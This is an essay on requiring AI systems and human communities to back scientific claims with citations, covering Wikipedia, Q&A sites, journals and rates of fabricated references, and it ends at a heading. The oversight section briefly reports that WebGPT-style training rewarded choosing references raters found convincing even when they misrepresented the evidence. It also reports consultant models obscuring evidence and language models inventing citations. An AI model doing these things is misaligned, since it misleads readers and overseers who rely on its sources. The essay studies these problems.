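# Requiring AI systems to support scientific claims with citations and evidence

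## What does it mean to support a scientific claim?

A source requirement is a rule that anyone who makes an assertion must point to evidence for it. Wikipedia, scientific journals and some moderated question-and-answer sites have such rules for their contributors, and AI developers have begun to build similar ones into systems that answer scientific questions. If the sentence "vitamin D supplements prevent colds" is followed by a citation, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it is good enough evidence for believing the sentence or acting on it.

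In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) ask nearly the same questions about health answers written by AI, and tie the last one to the reader's circumstances and plans. They argue that the usual display of citations often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, and they have not tested its framework, but the questions are useful because an answer can pass one and fail the next.

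### Three invented citations

Suppose an answer about vitamin D cites "Harmon (2019)", with a journal, volume and page numbers, but no such article exists. A reader who looks up this fabricated citation will find nothing, and still won't know whether the claim about vitamin D is true.

Suppose instead that the answer cites "Okafor (2021)", a real trial listed in any medical database. Okafor gave supplements to 600 nursing-home residents and found fewer colds only among those who had started with very low vitamin D levels. The trial therefore does not support the unqualified sentence. Citing a real work for a claim it does not support is a quotation error.

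Now let the citation be "Brandt (2020)". Brandt asked 40 customers of a health-food shop whether they had caught fewer colds since they began taking vitamin D. Most said yes, and Brandt concluded that the supplements prevent colds. The article exists and supports the sentence word for word. It is also very weak evidence: there is no comparison group, and people who buy a supplement tend to expect it to work. (Researchers have run many real trials on the question; rating how much confidence such a body of studies justifies is the business of evidence grading.)

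Each failure needs a different check. Software can catch Harmon by looking the reference up in a bibliographic database such as PubMed or CrossRef, but, as *SemanticCite* (2025) points out, a lookup cannot establish whether the claim matches the content of the work. Okafor would pass the lookup, and Brandt would also pass a reading of the full text. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report a real case like Brandt in *WebGPT*. They trained a language model at OpenAI to search the web and quote pages in support of its answers. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, the system answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought. The researchers chose this example to show a failure, which they attributed to an unreliable source.

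### Claim, citation and support

A claim is a single statement that a person can check on its own as true or false. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "standalone proposition" for a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time of speaking is fixed. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't say when he was 25. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" does qualify. The vitamin D sentence barely qualifies, because it leaves out the dose, the people who take it and whether "prevent" means all colds or some of them. The vaguer a sentence is, the easier it is to find a source that seems to fit.

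One sentence can also hold several claims. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on automatic checking of attributions, gives the example of checking "The study involved 500 participants from 12 countries" against a source that gives 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The number of participants matches but the number of countries does not, so the sentence as a whole fails. A checker who looked only for the study and its size would have accepted it.

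A citation points from a claim to a source that someone offers as support, whether or not the source supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation more strictly, as a link between a statement and a document that does support it, so under that definition a citation can't be wrong. The paper also gives an example in which an answer about the biggest penguin in the world has a citation after the single word "tallest". Anyone checking that citation first has to reconstruct the full claim, which is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

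A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source would agree that the claim is there. Rashkin and colleagues test this by asking whether a typical listener would affirm, with some chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the passage and *s* is the claim. The passage need not contain the claim word for word. If it says that Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 at the release. But Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and fail any output that dropped important context or changed even a slight detail. "According to Okafor, vitamin D supplements prevent colds" fails because it leaves out important context.

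The test is limited for scientific claims because annotators could set aside an item if understanding its source required expert knowledge, as many scientific papers do. The "careful reader" in the definition must therefore be someone who can understand the source, which excludes most people when the source is an immunology paper.

Rashkin and colleagues also deliberately leave truth out of the definition, and treat source quality as a matter for separate measures. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, instead asked raters whether the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Brandt's survey supports the vitamin D sentence on Rashkin and colleagues' narrower definition, but a sceptical rater following the instructions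 of Menick and colleagues could well mark it as unsupported. The narrower definition is better for diagnosis because it separates misreported sources from weak ones. The writer has to correct the sentence in the first case and find better evidence in the second.

### Who loses when nobody shows anything

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence or lose the point. It determines what happens to a claim when nobody supplies evidence, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose an article says, without support, that vitamin D supplements prevent colds. If the burden lies with the writer, an editor should remove the sentence, but if it lies with the doubter, the sentence stays until someone produces a study against it.

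In law, the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that it is logically independent of the burden of proof. In their stylised lawsuit, both parties have perfectly reliable evidence of what happened, such as an undisputed videotape. Both know what is on it, and both expect the court to find for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. If the tape is not played, the court can infer that it would have hurt the defendant, who would otherwise have played it. This inference holds whether the court wants to be 1 percent sure or 99 percent sure. Publishers can also set the two rules independently. A website might demand a source for every sentence but accept any blog, in which case Brandt's survey would be more than enough. A medical journal might let textbook facts pass without a reference but reject Brandt's survey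 outright.

The phrase "burden of proof" has two legal meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a US Supreme Court case about schooling for a disabled child, Justice O'Connor (2005) distinguished the burden of production (who must come forward with evidence) from the burden of persuasion (who loses if the evidence is closely balanced). Who bears the burden of persuasion can change the outcome. An administrative judge in that case found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court finally put the burden on whichever side asks for a change. The relevant sense for citations is the burden of production, since someone has to come forward with a source.

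Why should that be the person who makes the claim? Hay and Spier offer an answer from cost. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *w* the writer's cost of showing that it is true, and *r* the reader's cost of showing that it is false. Carried over from the courtroom, their rule puts the burden on the writer when

*p* × *w* < (1 − *p*) × *r*.

A writer who already has the source open might need one minute to cite it, while a reader starting from nothing might need an hour to refute the claim. If 90 percent of the writer's claims are true, citing the true ones would take the writer an average of 0.9 minutes per claim, and refuting the false ones would take the reader an average of 6, so the writer should carry the burden. At 99 percent, the averages are 0.99 and 0.6 minutes, so the burden shifts to the reader, and a very accurate writer would seem to be excused from giving sources.

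That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that both sides know what the evidence shows, which suits a lawsuit but not a reader. Under that assumption, the reader spends the hour only on claims that are false. Real readers do not know which claims are false, so to catch the one false claim in a hundred they would have to investigate all hundred, at an hour each. The case for making the writer cite is therefore as strong as before. Hay and Spier describe a similar waste in litigation, where a party who cannot tell which of the opponent's files matter may reasonably demand all of them.

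The parents in *Schaffer* made a related argument, that nobody should have to prove facts known mainly to the other side. O'Connor called this their most plausible argument. She rejected it because the law already made up for the imbalance by giving parents a right to see the school's records and to obtain an independent evaluation. Someone reading an AI system's answer has no such access to the evidence unless the answer comes with its sources.

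### Checking and credit

Citations let other people check a claim and give credit to whoever did the work. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) lists letting users validate a model's claims first among the purposes of attribution, and this purpose is the one that bears on whether to believe a claim. An author who copies a reference from someone else's list without reading the work still credits the right person but hasn't checked the evidence. This may be common. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who traced how misprints spread between reference lists and estimated that 70 to 90 percent of citations are copied without reading. Their method is indirect, since a person can copy a reference and also read the work, so the figure is best taken as a sign that a citation doesn't prove the person citing a work has read it.

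Checking matters most when the reader knows less than the speaker. A respiratory physician can compare the vitamin D sentence with trials she remembers, but a parent in a pharmacy can only take it on trust or look at the source. Nakano and colleagues found references valuable for this reason. Without them, judging an answer's accuracy often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Judging how well a set of sources supports a claim is much easier, and it is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for doing it. However, Peng and Feng caution that the people who most need to check may lack the time, database access, language or background to do so.

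### What a language model does when it cites

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the continuations it calculates to be likely. When a model gives a reference without looking it up, it produces the reference in the same way. "Harmon (2019)", for example, would be a name and a year that plausibly follow the words before them. The reference may be to a real paper that appeared often in the training text, or it may be invented, and the two look alike on the page.

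Retrieval changes what the model has in front of it. A search component looks through a collection of documents or the web, and the model receives the passages found before it answers. GopherCite, the system that Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind, passed the user's question to Google Search, showed the model as much of the resulting pages as would fit, and had it write an answer followed by a quotation. In their notation, with *c* for the retrieved documents and the vertical bar read as "given",

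P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*).

The quotation is still generated text, which the model produces after the answer to go with it. The quotations were dependable because, in quotation mode, the model could output only exact strings from the retrieved pages. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee citation faithfulness, a further property that requires the answer to have actually depended on the source.

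This establishes that the quoted passage exists, but it does much less to answer the other two questions. Human raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported 80 percent of the time on a filtered set of factual questions and 67 percent of the time on questions that called for an explanation. The system also treated whatever pages the search returned as reliable, and Menick and colleagues warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. Retrieval makes problems like Harmon rarer, but problems like Okafor and Brandt remain.

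### A source requirement as oversight

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define "scalable oversight" as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In their experiments, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard questions than either the assistant or people working alone. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, but the experiments tested conversation rather than citation.

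Requiring sources is a modest form of such oversight because it lets people check answers they could not have produced themselves. The parent in the pharmacy cannot run a trial or survey the literature, but she can open Okafor's paper and, if it is written plainly enough, find the line about residents with very low levels.

Requiring sources also fits the way people use these systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed model is often just someone deciding whether to accept a single answer. Researchers study this situation in an experimental setup called consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. When the consultant has the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse than in a debate between two models. In the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose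 because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when every claim must have a source.

But the speaker still chooses which evidence to show. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their training procedure rewarded a model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even where those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. A parent who follows a citation to Brandt can confirm that the article exists and supports the sentence, but she won't learn about Okafor from it. An answer therefore should not count as verified merely because a person could have checked it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, argues that human review is itself a stage of verification whose reliability somebody has to establish.

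## How do expert communities make people back up their claims?

Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, the Reddit forum AskHistorians and scientific journals have all had to decide who supplies the evidence for a claim, who looks at it, and what happens if it is missing or poor. Their rules differ a lot, partly because they have different kinds of contributors. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles under a pseudonym, while researchers sign their names to journal articles.

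### Wikipedia

As of April 2024, Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores material. The editor meets this burden with an inline citation (one attached to the passage itself) to a reliable source that "directly supports" the material. A source directly supports material if it explicitly contains the information, which is close to the strict test that Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators.

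Many sentences on Wikipedia need no citation. Editors must cite sources for quotations, for contentious material about living or recently dead people, and for anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. For everything else, the no original research policy requires only that a published source exist, even if nobody cites it. The policy's example is "The capital of France is Paris." Routine arithmetic, such as working out a person's age, is also exempt. Editors therefore focus on citing claims that people doubt, and a false sentence that nobody doubts can stay unsourced for a long time.

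A Wikipedia editor who doubts a sentence can tag it "citation needed", which readers see in the text. Editors use the tag "verification needed" to request a check of whether an existing citation supports the sentence, and "failed verification" when they have checked and found that it doesn't. They use a separate noticeboard to argue about whether a source is reliable enough.

Wikipedia editors can also delete unsourced material. How soon they should do so depends on the material and the state of the article, but they must remove unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted a stricter approach. In a 2006 email quoted in the policy's notes, he complained that editors were tagging things somebody had "heard somewhere" when they should be removing them "aggressively".

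Wikipedia's ban on original research prohibits editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Checking citations one at a time would miss this failure. The policy gives the example of a sentence that states the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace and then adds that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Each half may be perfectly sourced, but together they imply that the UN has failed. Writing "only 160 wars" would instead imply that it has succeeded. Either version needs a published source that makes the argument.

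Wikipedia requires better sources for medical claims than for other claims. The October 2020 version of its medical sourcing guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, tells editors to rely on reviews that summarise many studies, on textbooks and on statements from major health bodies, and generally to avoid papers that report a single study. One reason is that single studies often don't hold up. The guideline cites scientists at the drug company Amgen, who could replicate the results of only 6 out of 53 high-impact publications. The rule applies to any medical claim, whatever article it appears in. In the guideline's invented example of Dr Foster's Magic Purple Pills, the claim that the pills cure everything needs a medical source, but the year they went on sale needs only an ordinary reliable source.

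Editors also rank evidence by type of study, though more crudely than formal grading systems such as GRADE. Meta-analyses of randomised trials, which pool the results of several trials, rank highest, followed by individual trials, then observational studies and surveys. Case reports of single patients generally fall below the minimum standard. Editors may not reject a meta-analysis in favour of a lower-ranked study because they personally object to how it was funded or which trials it included. This lets people without medical training apply the rule, but it also means that a statistician who spots a real flaw in a meta-analysis can do little about it without a published critique.

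### One sentence from insertion to deletion

Suppose an editor called Tom adds "Vitamin D supplements prevent colds" to an article without citing a source. On most articles nobody has to approve an edit first, so readers see the sentence at once.

Another editor, Ines, doubts it. The policy encourages her to look for a source herself before she tags or removes anything. She finds none that supports the sentence as it stands, so she adds "citation needed" and explains on the article's discussion page that she doubts such a source exists. The policy sets no deadline, and when nobody has replied after a few weeks, she deletes the sentence.

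Tom puts the sentence back, commenting that everybody knows it is true. This breaks the rule that whoever restores challenged material must cite a source. According to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, the rule applies even if he believes Ines is wrong. She doesn't have to prove anything about vitamin D, and she can delete the sentence again.

Tom restores it once more, this time citing Brandt's survey of 40 health-food customers, one of the three invented sources from the previous section. Part of the burden now moves to Ines, because once an editor has supplied a source that he believes in good faith to be sufficient, anyone who removes the material must give specific reasons. She has good reasons, since a single study is not normally acceptable for a medical claim and a customer survey ranks near the bottom of the guideline's list.

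Tom cites Okafor's trial instead. Ines reads it, finds that only residents with very low vitamin D levels had fewer colds, and adds "failed verification". Tom could rewrite the sentence to match the trial and say that it reports a single study. The guideline allows this for some studies, such as large randomised trials with surprising results. But editors should replace the trial with a review when one appears, and remove both the sentence and the source if none appears within a reasonable time. If Tom finds a recent systematic review, which uses a stated method to search for all the relevant trials, he can summarise its conclusion. The sentence will then probably stay in a more qualified form.

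Harmon's non-existent article might have given Ines more trouble than either real one. Editors aren't allowed to reject a source just because it is hard or expensive to get, so failing to find the article online was not enough reason for Ines to dismiss it. She could ask Tom to quote the relevant passage, or ask other volunteers with library access to look for it, but either would take far longer than it took Tom to type the reference.

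Some Wikipedia editors think that others apply the burden of providing sources too mechanically. On the verifiability policy's talk page, one editor described an experienced colleague who had drawn repeated complaints for deleting text because it had carried a "citation needed" tag for too long, even though nobody seriously doubted it. The editor conceded that a strict reading of the policy allowed this, but thought it unhelpful because the colleague had not tried to find sources first.

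### Two question-and-answer sites

On Skeptics Stack Exchange, users ask whether a claim is true and other users answer. The site accepts questions only about "notable" claims, meaning claims that people are making, because its volunteers do not want to spend their time researching ideas that nobody believes. According to the site's guide *I am a new user here on Skeptics.SE*, a good question quotes a statement by someone well known, or by several less well-known people, and asks whether it is true. Users have acknowledged that enforcement of the notability rule was sometimes contentious and, in the site's early days, inconsistent.

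Answers must have references, and their writers should expect other users to check them. The site doesn't allow anecdotes or testimonials, and generally doesn't allow original research. An argument from logic needs evidence for its premises, even when the question looks like a physics exercise, such as whether a person gets wetter by running or walking in the rain. In 2013 a moderator noted that the top answer to that question cited an experiment in which people had run through rain, and had twelve times as many votes as an answer that modeled the walker as a box.

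Moderators on Skeptics Stack Exchange delete answers that have no references. According to a list of reasons on the site, they may also delete answers whose references are too weak or do not support the conclusion. Such strictness is unusual among Stack Exchange sites. In a comment in Earth Science Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Shall we have a "cite your sources" policy for answers?* (2014), a user pointed out that no other site on the network strictly required citations. A user of Judaism Stack Exchange later proposed a similar rule there, to delete answers that needed a Jewish source and lacked one.

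AskHistorians relies more on its moderators' judgement. Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, reports that people answering questions there may leave out their sources until someone asks for them, though many include them from the start. When asked, they must provide both primary sources (such as documents from the period) and secondary ones (such as historians' books), and may not rely on an encyclopedia. Moderators remove answers that are not in-depth and comprehensive, whether or not anyone asks for sources.

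Some users have "flair", a coloured label beside the username that names their field. The American Historical Association reports that users earn it by the quality of their answers to three questions on the forum, and that academic qualifications don't count. Applicants must also say they can back up their comments with sources on request, according to the terms reproduced in History News Network's *Historians on Reddit?*. The label partly substitutes for a citation, because moderators have checked the person's earlier answers and readers trust the next one on that basis.

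Elsewhere on Reddit, users vote on which answers rise to the top. The moderators told Gilbert that most voters lack the knowledge to judge an answer and favour what fits their own views, and that early answers get more votes whatever their quality. One user with flair had seen answers he would have graded C- get 30 or 40 votes before he arrived, while only 8 or 10 people saw his own.

### Journals

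A journal does most of its checking before publication. The editor sends a manuscript to referees, researchers in the same field who advise whether to publish it and what to change. Many journals also use checklists of what researchers must disclose for a given kind of study. Researchers reporting a clinical trial, for example, have to explain how they assigned patients to groups. Referees usually see only the manuscript, so they can judge whether the reported evidence would justify the conclusion, but they have to trust that the researchers reported it truthfully.

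Rules about data reduce the need for that trust a little. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) says all authors should be able to review the data behind their results. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have had access to the primary data, and editors may ask which authors did. Researchers should also register trials in a registry approved by the World Health Organization, so that others can compare their plan with what they published. ICMJE (2025) added guidance on authors' responsibility for the accuracy of their references.

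After publication, the burden of proof moves away from the authors. In COPE (2020), the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, set out the grounds for retracting an article, or formally withdrawing it. One was "clear evidence" that the findings were unreliable because of major error or fabrication. Authors rarely volunteer such evidence against themselves, so someone else usually has to produce it. A doubtful article can therefore stay in the literature for years, much as Tom's sentence stays in Wikipedia once he has a source that nobody has faulted.

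The committee's 2025 guidelines put some of the burden of proof back on authors. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should now retract an article if they cannot verify who wrote it. Uncooperative authors or an unfinished university investigation should not delay a retraction. If resolving a credible concern will take several months, editors should publish an "expression of concern" in the meantime to warn readers of a possible problem.

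Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose investigations have led to many retractions, welcomed the reduced reliance on universities but called the advice on timing too vague. Journals can take many months to publish a notice after deciding to retract, and he thought a few weeks should be enough. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs the committee, said it set no time limit because the time needed to reach a decision varies so much. This does not address Grey's complaint, which was about the delay after the decision.

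### The four compared

| | Wikipedia | Skeptics Stack Exchange | AskHistorians | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden | Whoever adds or restores material; someone who removes text with a good-faith source must give reasons | The person answering; the person asking must show that the claim is in circulation | The person answering | Authors before publication; mostly critics afterwards |
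| What triggers a check | A doubt, or a claim that someone is likely to doubt | Any answer | Any answer; a request, for sources | Submission; later, a complaint |
| Who checks | Any editor | Other users and moderators | Expert moderators | Editors and referees, then readers |
| Penalty | A tag or deletion | Deletion | Deletion, or a ban for some offences | Rejection, correction, expression of concern or retraction |
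| What needs no source | Facts nobody is likely to dispute; routine arithmetic | Reasoning from premises that have evidence | A good answer, until someone asks | The authors' own findings, for which they must show methods and data |

Of the four, only journals check material before readers see it, and only journals welcome original findings. Authors can't cite an earlier publication for a new finding, so they have to show how they got it. Contributors to the other three can rely on work that somebody else has already checked.

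### Do such rules improve answers?

Gilbert's study of AskHistorians provides some figures, though she designed it to describe the moderators' work rather than to measure the effect of the rules. She observed the forum from April 2017 to March 2018, interviewed 18 members, received detailed messages from four more, and obtained the complete log of one very popular discussion, including comments the moderators had removed.

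The discussion was about a set of photographs of soldiers watching a sex show. Users left 723 comments, of which 39 remained at the end. Most of the removed comments weren't about history. When a moderator counted 594 comments partway through, 534 were questions or complaints about the removals, and most of the other 60 were one-liners. Reddit included removed comments in the total it displayed, so new visitors expected hundreds of answers and found almost none. Many then posted to ask where the comments were, and the moderators had to remove those posts too.

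In the moderators' 2016 census, 91.6 percent of the 3,893 respondents thought the moderation was about right. However, the forum had about 500,000 subscribers, and people whom the rules had driven away were unlikely to respond. A moderator separately checked the 50 most popular posts of each month over two years and found that 96 percent had received a response. This counts against the complaint that strict rules leave questions unanswered, at least for popular questions, but it doesn't show that strict rules led to better answers than looser ones would have.

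To find out whether the rules improve answers, a researcher would need a comparison, such as having historians rate answers from before and after a rule change without knowing which were which. To see whether the rules drive people away, she would need to follow newcomers after their first deletion. Gilbert cites research by Jhaver and colleagues suggesting that users can learn a community's norms from a removal when someone explains why it happened.

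### What the rules depend on

Deleting a comment is a weak punishment if it took ten seconds to write, and so is a ban when anyone can open a new Reddit account with a username and password. Users with flair have more to lose, because they had to write several good answers to earn it and would have to start again with a new account. A retraction is a harsher punishment still, since it attaches to a researcher's real name. Wikipedia's basic rule depends less on identity, because an unsourced sentence breaks it no matter who wrote it. But editors deciding whether Tom offered Brandt's survey in good faith will want to know what else he has added, and they can look that up only if he has kept the same account.

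Checkers also have to be able to keep up with the number of contributions. AskHistorians had 35 moderators for 593,788 subscribers in April 2017, or about 17,000 each. By September 2019 it had 40 for more than a million, or over 25,000 each. Most subscribers never post, so these ratios exaggerate the work, but moderators were already using software to flag comments that probably broke the rules. Writing a good answer also takes time. One moderator cycled to a library to read an article he could not get online.

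A moderator who specialises in the Holocaust gave Gilbert an example of the imbalance. A denier can write in one line that crematoria do not produce smoke, and the historian then has to explain how crematoria work. By Hay and Spier's reasoning, the writer should carry the burden of proof because showing that the claim is false would take the reader enormous effort.

The expertise that checkers need depends partly on a community's rules. AskHistorians needs moderators who can recognise a poor answer about medieval taxation, and they consult one another when they are unsure. Wikipedia's editors need less expertise because they may use a primary source only for plain statements of fact that any educated person could verify by reading it, and must leave interpretation to published secondary sources. Ines can apply the medical guideline without knowing any immunology because the people who wrote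 the reviews have already interpreted the research.

### Objections and replies

Rules like these favour what authorities have already published, even when it is wrong. Wikipedia's policy used to state openly that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Wales has written that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an ancillary article, even if it is true and its supporters can prove it. A lone researcher who is right therefore has to wait until others agree in print.

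Wikipedia's page on verifiability and truth, an essay by editors, argues that without this arrangement, editors would fight over what each of them believed. They instead leave the question to third parties they can trust to establish the facts. The policy also requires them to present both sides when reliable sources disagree. The essay's argument is a good reason for pseudonymous volunteers not to settle scientific disputes themselves, but it assumes that the published literature is right more often than they would be. Even prominent papers can be unreliable, and Amgen could confirm the findings of only 6 out of 53. Relying on reviews helps, but reviews draw on the same papers.

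Source rules can also put newcomers off. According to the Skeptics guide, the site can seem "a little hostile", and its standards surprise perhaps most first-time users. The guide defends the standards on the grounds that they make the answers reliable and that users appreciate a good answer more because it is harder to write. Many of the comments that moderators removed from the AskHistorians discussion were impatient. One visitor wrote that he would rather have speculation and anecdotes than a page of deletions.

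It is hard to tell how many knowledgeable people the rules keep away, because people can have other reasons for not answering. An African reader told the forum that they could probably answer a few of its questions, but that the questions were "worded negatively" and correcting the stereotypes took too much energy, which removing the source requirement would not have helped.

Unpublished knowledge is harder to handle. A midwife with thirty years' experience can't add what she has learned to Wikipedia, because readers would have no way to check it and the encyclopedia would become the primary source. However, Wikipedia's policy defines publication broadly, including documents in a public archive and even inscriptions on tombstones, and it allows some self-published work by established experts. AskHistorians is more open to self-taught people, who can earn flair on the same terms as professors,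 but they too must be able to provide sources when asked.

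## Where does community enforcement break down at scale?

Even in medical journals, authors misreported their sources at a high and steady rate long before chatbots could supply references. Language models have since added large numbers of references to works that do not exist, and most of the new rules deal only with these fabricated references.

### How often people misreport their sources

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 citations published between 1984 and 2022. In each study, researchers checked whether the sources cited in medical publications supported the text. An estimated 16.9 percent of citations were wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). About 8.0 percent were seriously wrong, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all.

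De Lacey and colleagues, who ran one of the first of these studies in 1985, found examples of both. The statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome rested on sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was a reference to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many researchers also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. The review might well contain the claim, so the rate of quotation errors in the strict sense is probably somewhat below 16.9 percent.

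The studies' results varied so widely that, by Baethge and Jergas's calculation, a new study could plausibly report anything from 5 to 46 percent. They found no improvement over four decades, and authors in prestigious journals did only slightly better than others.

Jergas and Baethge's earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), put the total error rate at 25.4 percent. The later figure of 16.9 percent is lower because the calculation changed. Many studies divide the number of errors by the number of works in the reference list, but authors cite each work 1.56 times on average. If 100 listed works account for 25 errors, the rate is 25 percent per work but 16 percent per citation, because the text cites those works 156 times. Baethge and Jergas got 17.0 percent when they applied the new method to the 28 older studies.

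Authors can also misreport the same work repeatedly. Jergas and Baethge describe a study of 150 references to a single article on hand surgery, of which 53 were seriously wrong and another 23 slightly wrong. They excluded such studies from their main estimate, since researchers may choose to trace an article because they have noticed people misquoting it.

In all of these cases, the cited source fails to support the claim. The 2015 review couldn't have measured fabrication, because it excluded any reference too garbled for the researchers to trace. At the time, the natural explanation for a missing source was a bad typing error.

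### Forty references at five minutes each

Referees rarely look up every reference, and a rough calculation shows why. NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, received 21,575 submissions in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that each has 40 references and that a referee needs five minutes to find one and compare its title, authors and year with the entry in the list. Then

21,575 × 40 × 5 minutes ≈ 72,000 hours,

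which is about 40 people working full time for a year. That buys only an answer to whether the sources exist. If reading enough of a source to judge whether it supports the claim takes half an hour, the total passes 430,000 hours.

A language model can write 40 plausible references in well under a minute. Before such models, inventing a convincing reference required knowing something about who worked on a subject and what they might have called a paper, and anyone who knew that could usually find a real one. Authors still carry the burden of proof, but they can now appear to meet it with almost no effort, while checking their references takes nearly as much work as before.

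Computer science conferences saw the results early. A January 2026 analysis, reported by Nature, found at least one suspect citation in 2.6 percent of 2025 papers, up from about 0.3 percent in 2024. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two more counts. Sakai and colleagues found about 300 affected papers at the ACL conferences on computational linguistics, and GPTZero reported 100 new cases in papers that had passed peer review and been accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, which gives it a reason to look hard for such cases and publicise them.

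### Counting fabrications without identifying them

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many citations are fabricated without identifying which ones. They used 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv (preprints, or papers posted before peer review, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science and law) and a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central (peer-reviewed biomedical articles).

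Their software extracted each reference's title, searched for it in an index built from two large research catalogues, and matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. A second attempt at extracting the titles reduced it to 1.54 percent. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

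Even after all this, some unmatched references were to real works that the catalogues lacked or the software had misread. But the unmatched share had been fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues took that level as the ordinary rate of error and attributed the rise above it to language models. In simplified form,

fabricated references in a month ≈ (unmatched share that month − unmatched share before language models) × all references that month.

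If 1.0 percent of references matched nothing in 2021 and 1.4 percent match nothing now, the method estimates that 0.4 percent of current references are fabricated, but it can't identify which ones.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.39 percent of references on arXiv were fabricated, as were 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have taken in 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025.

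Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also inflate this number, such as a trend toward citing work too recent to be in the catalogues. But it would have had to start at about the right time in four collections with different subjects and formats. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs. They regard their total as a lower bound because they allowed for misspellings and formatting errors when matching references, and looked only for titles that don't exist.

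The fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the proportion of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. A referee skimming one of these papers therefore sees mostly real works, with perhaps one or two fabrications.

Affected papers tend to come from people who work alone or in small teams and have published little. On arXiv, their senior (last-named) authors had 62 percent fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers, though by 2025 they had caught up in yearly output. This weakens one of the main deterrents journals rely on, since a retraction does less harm to someone who does not yet have a reputation.

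### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But the moderators accept far more papers than they reject, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the fabricated citations got through. This figure reflects general screening, since arXiv's moderators don't set out to audit reference lists.

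Journal review appears to remove few fabricated references, even though editors and referees read the whole manuscript. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. That estimate depends on how well the researchers separated fabrications from real but obscure works, which can also go unmatched and which editors would have no reason to remove. Among biomedical journals, fabrication rates were markedly lower in the most influential tenth and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

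A fabricated reference becomes easier to mistake for a real one once it is in print. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that correspond to no real publication. An author who looks up one of these references will find it. Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because they accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. As authors copy fabricated references from one another, this check will miss more of them. Models trained on these papers may also learn the invented titles.

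### A twentyfold disagreement

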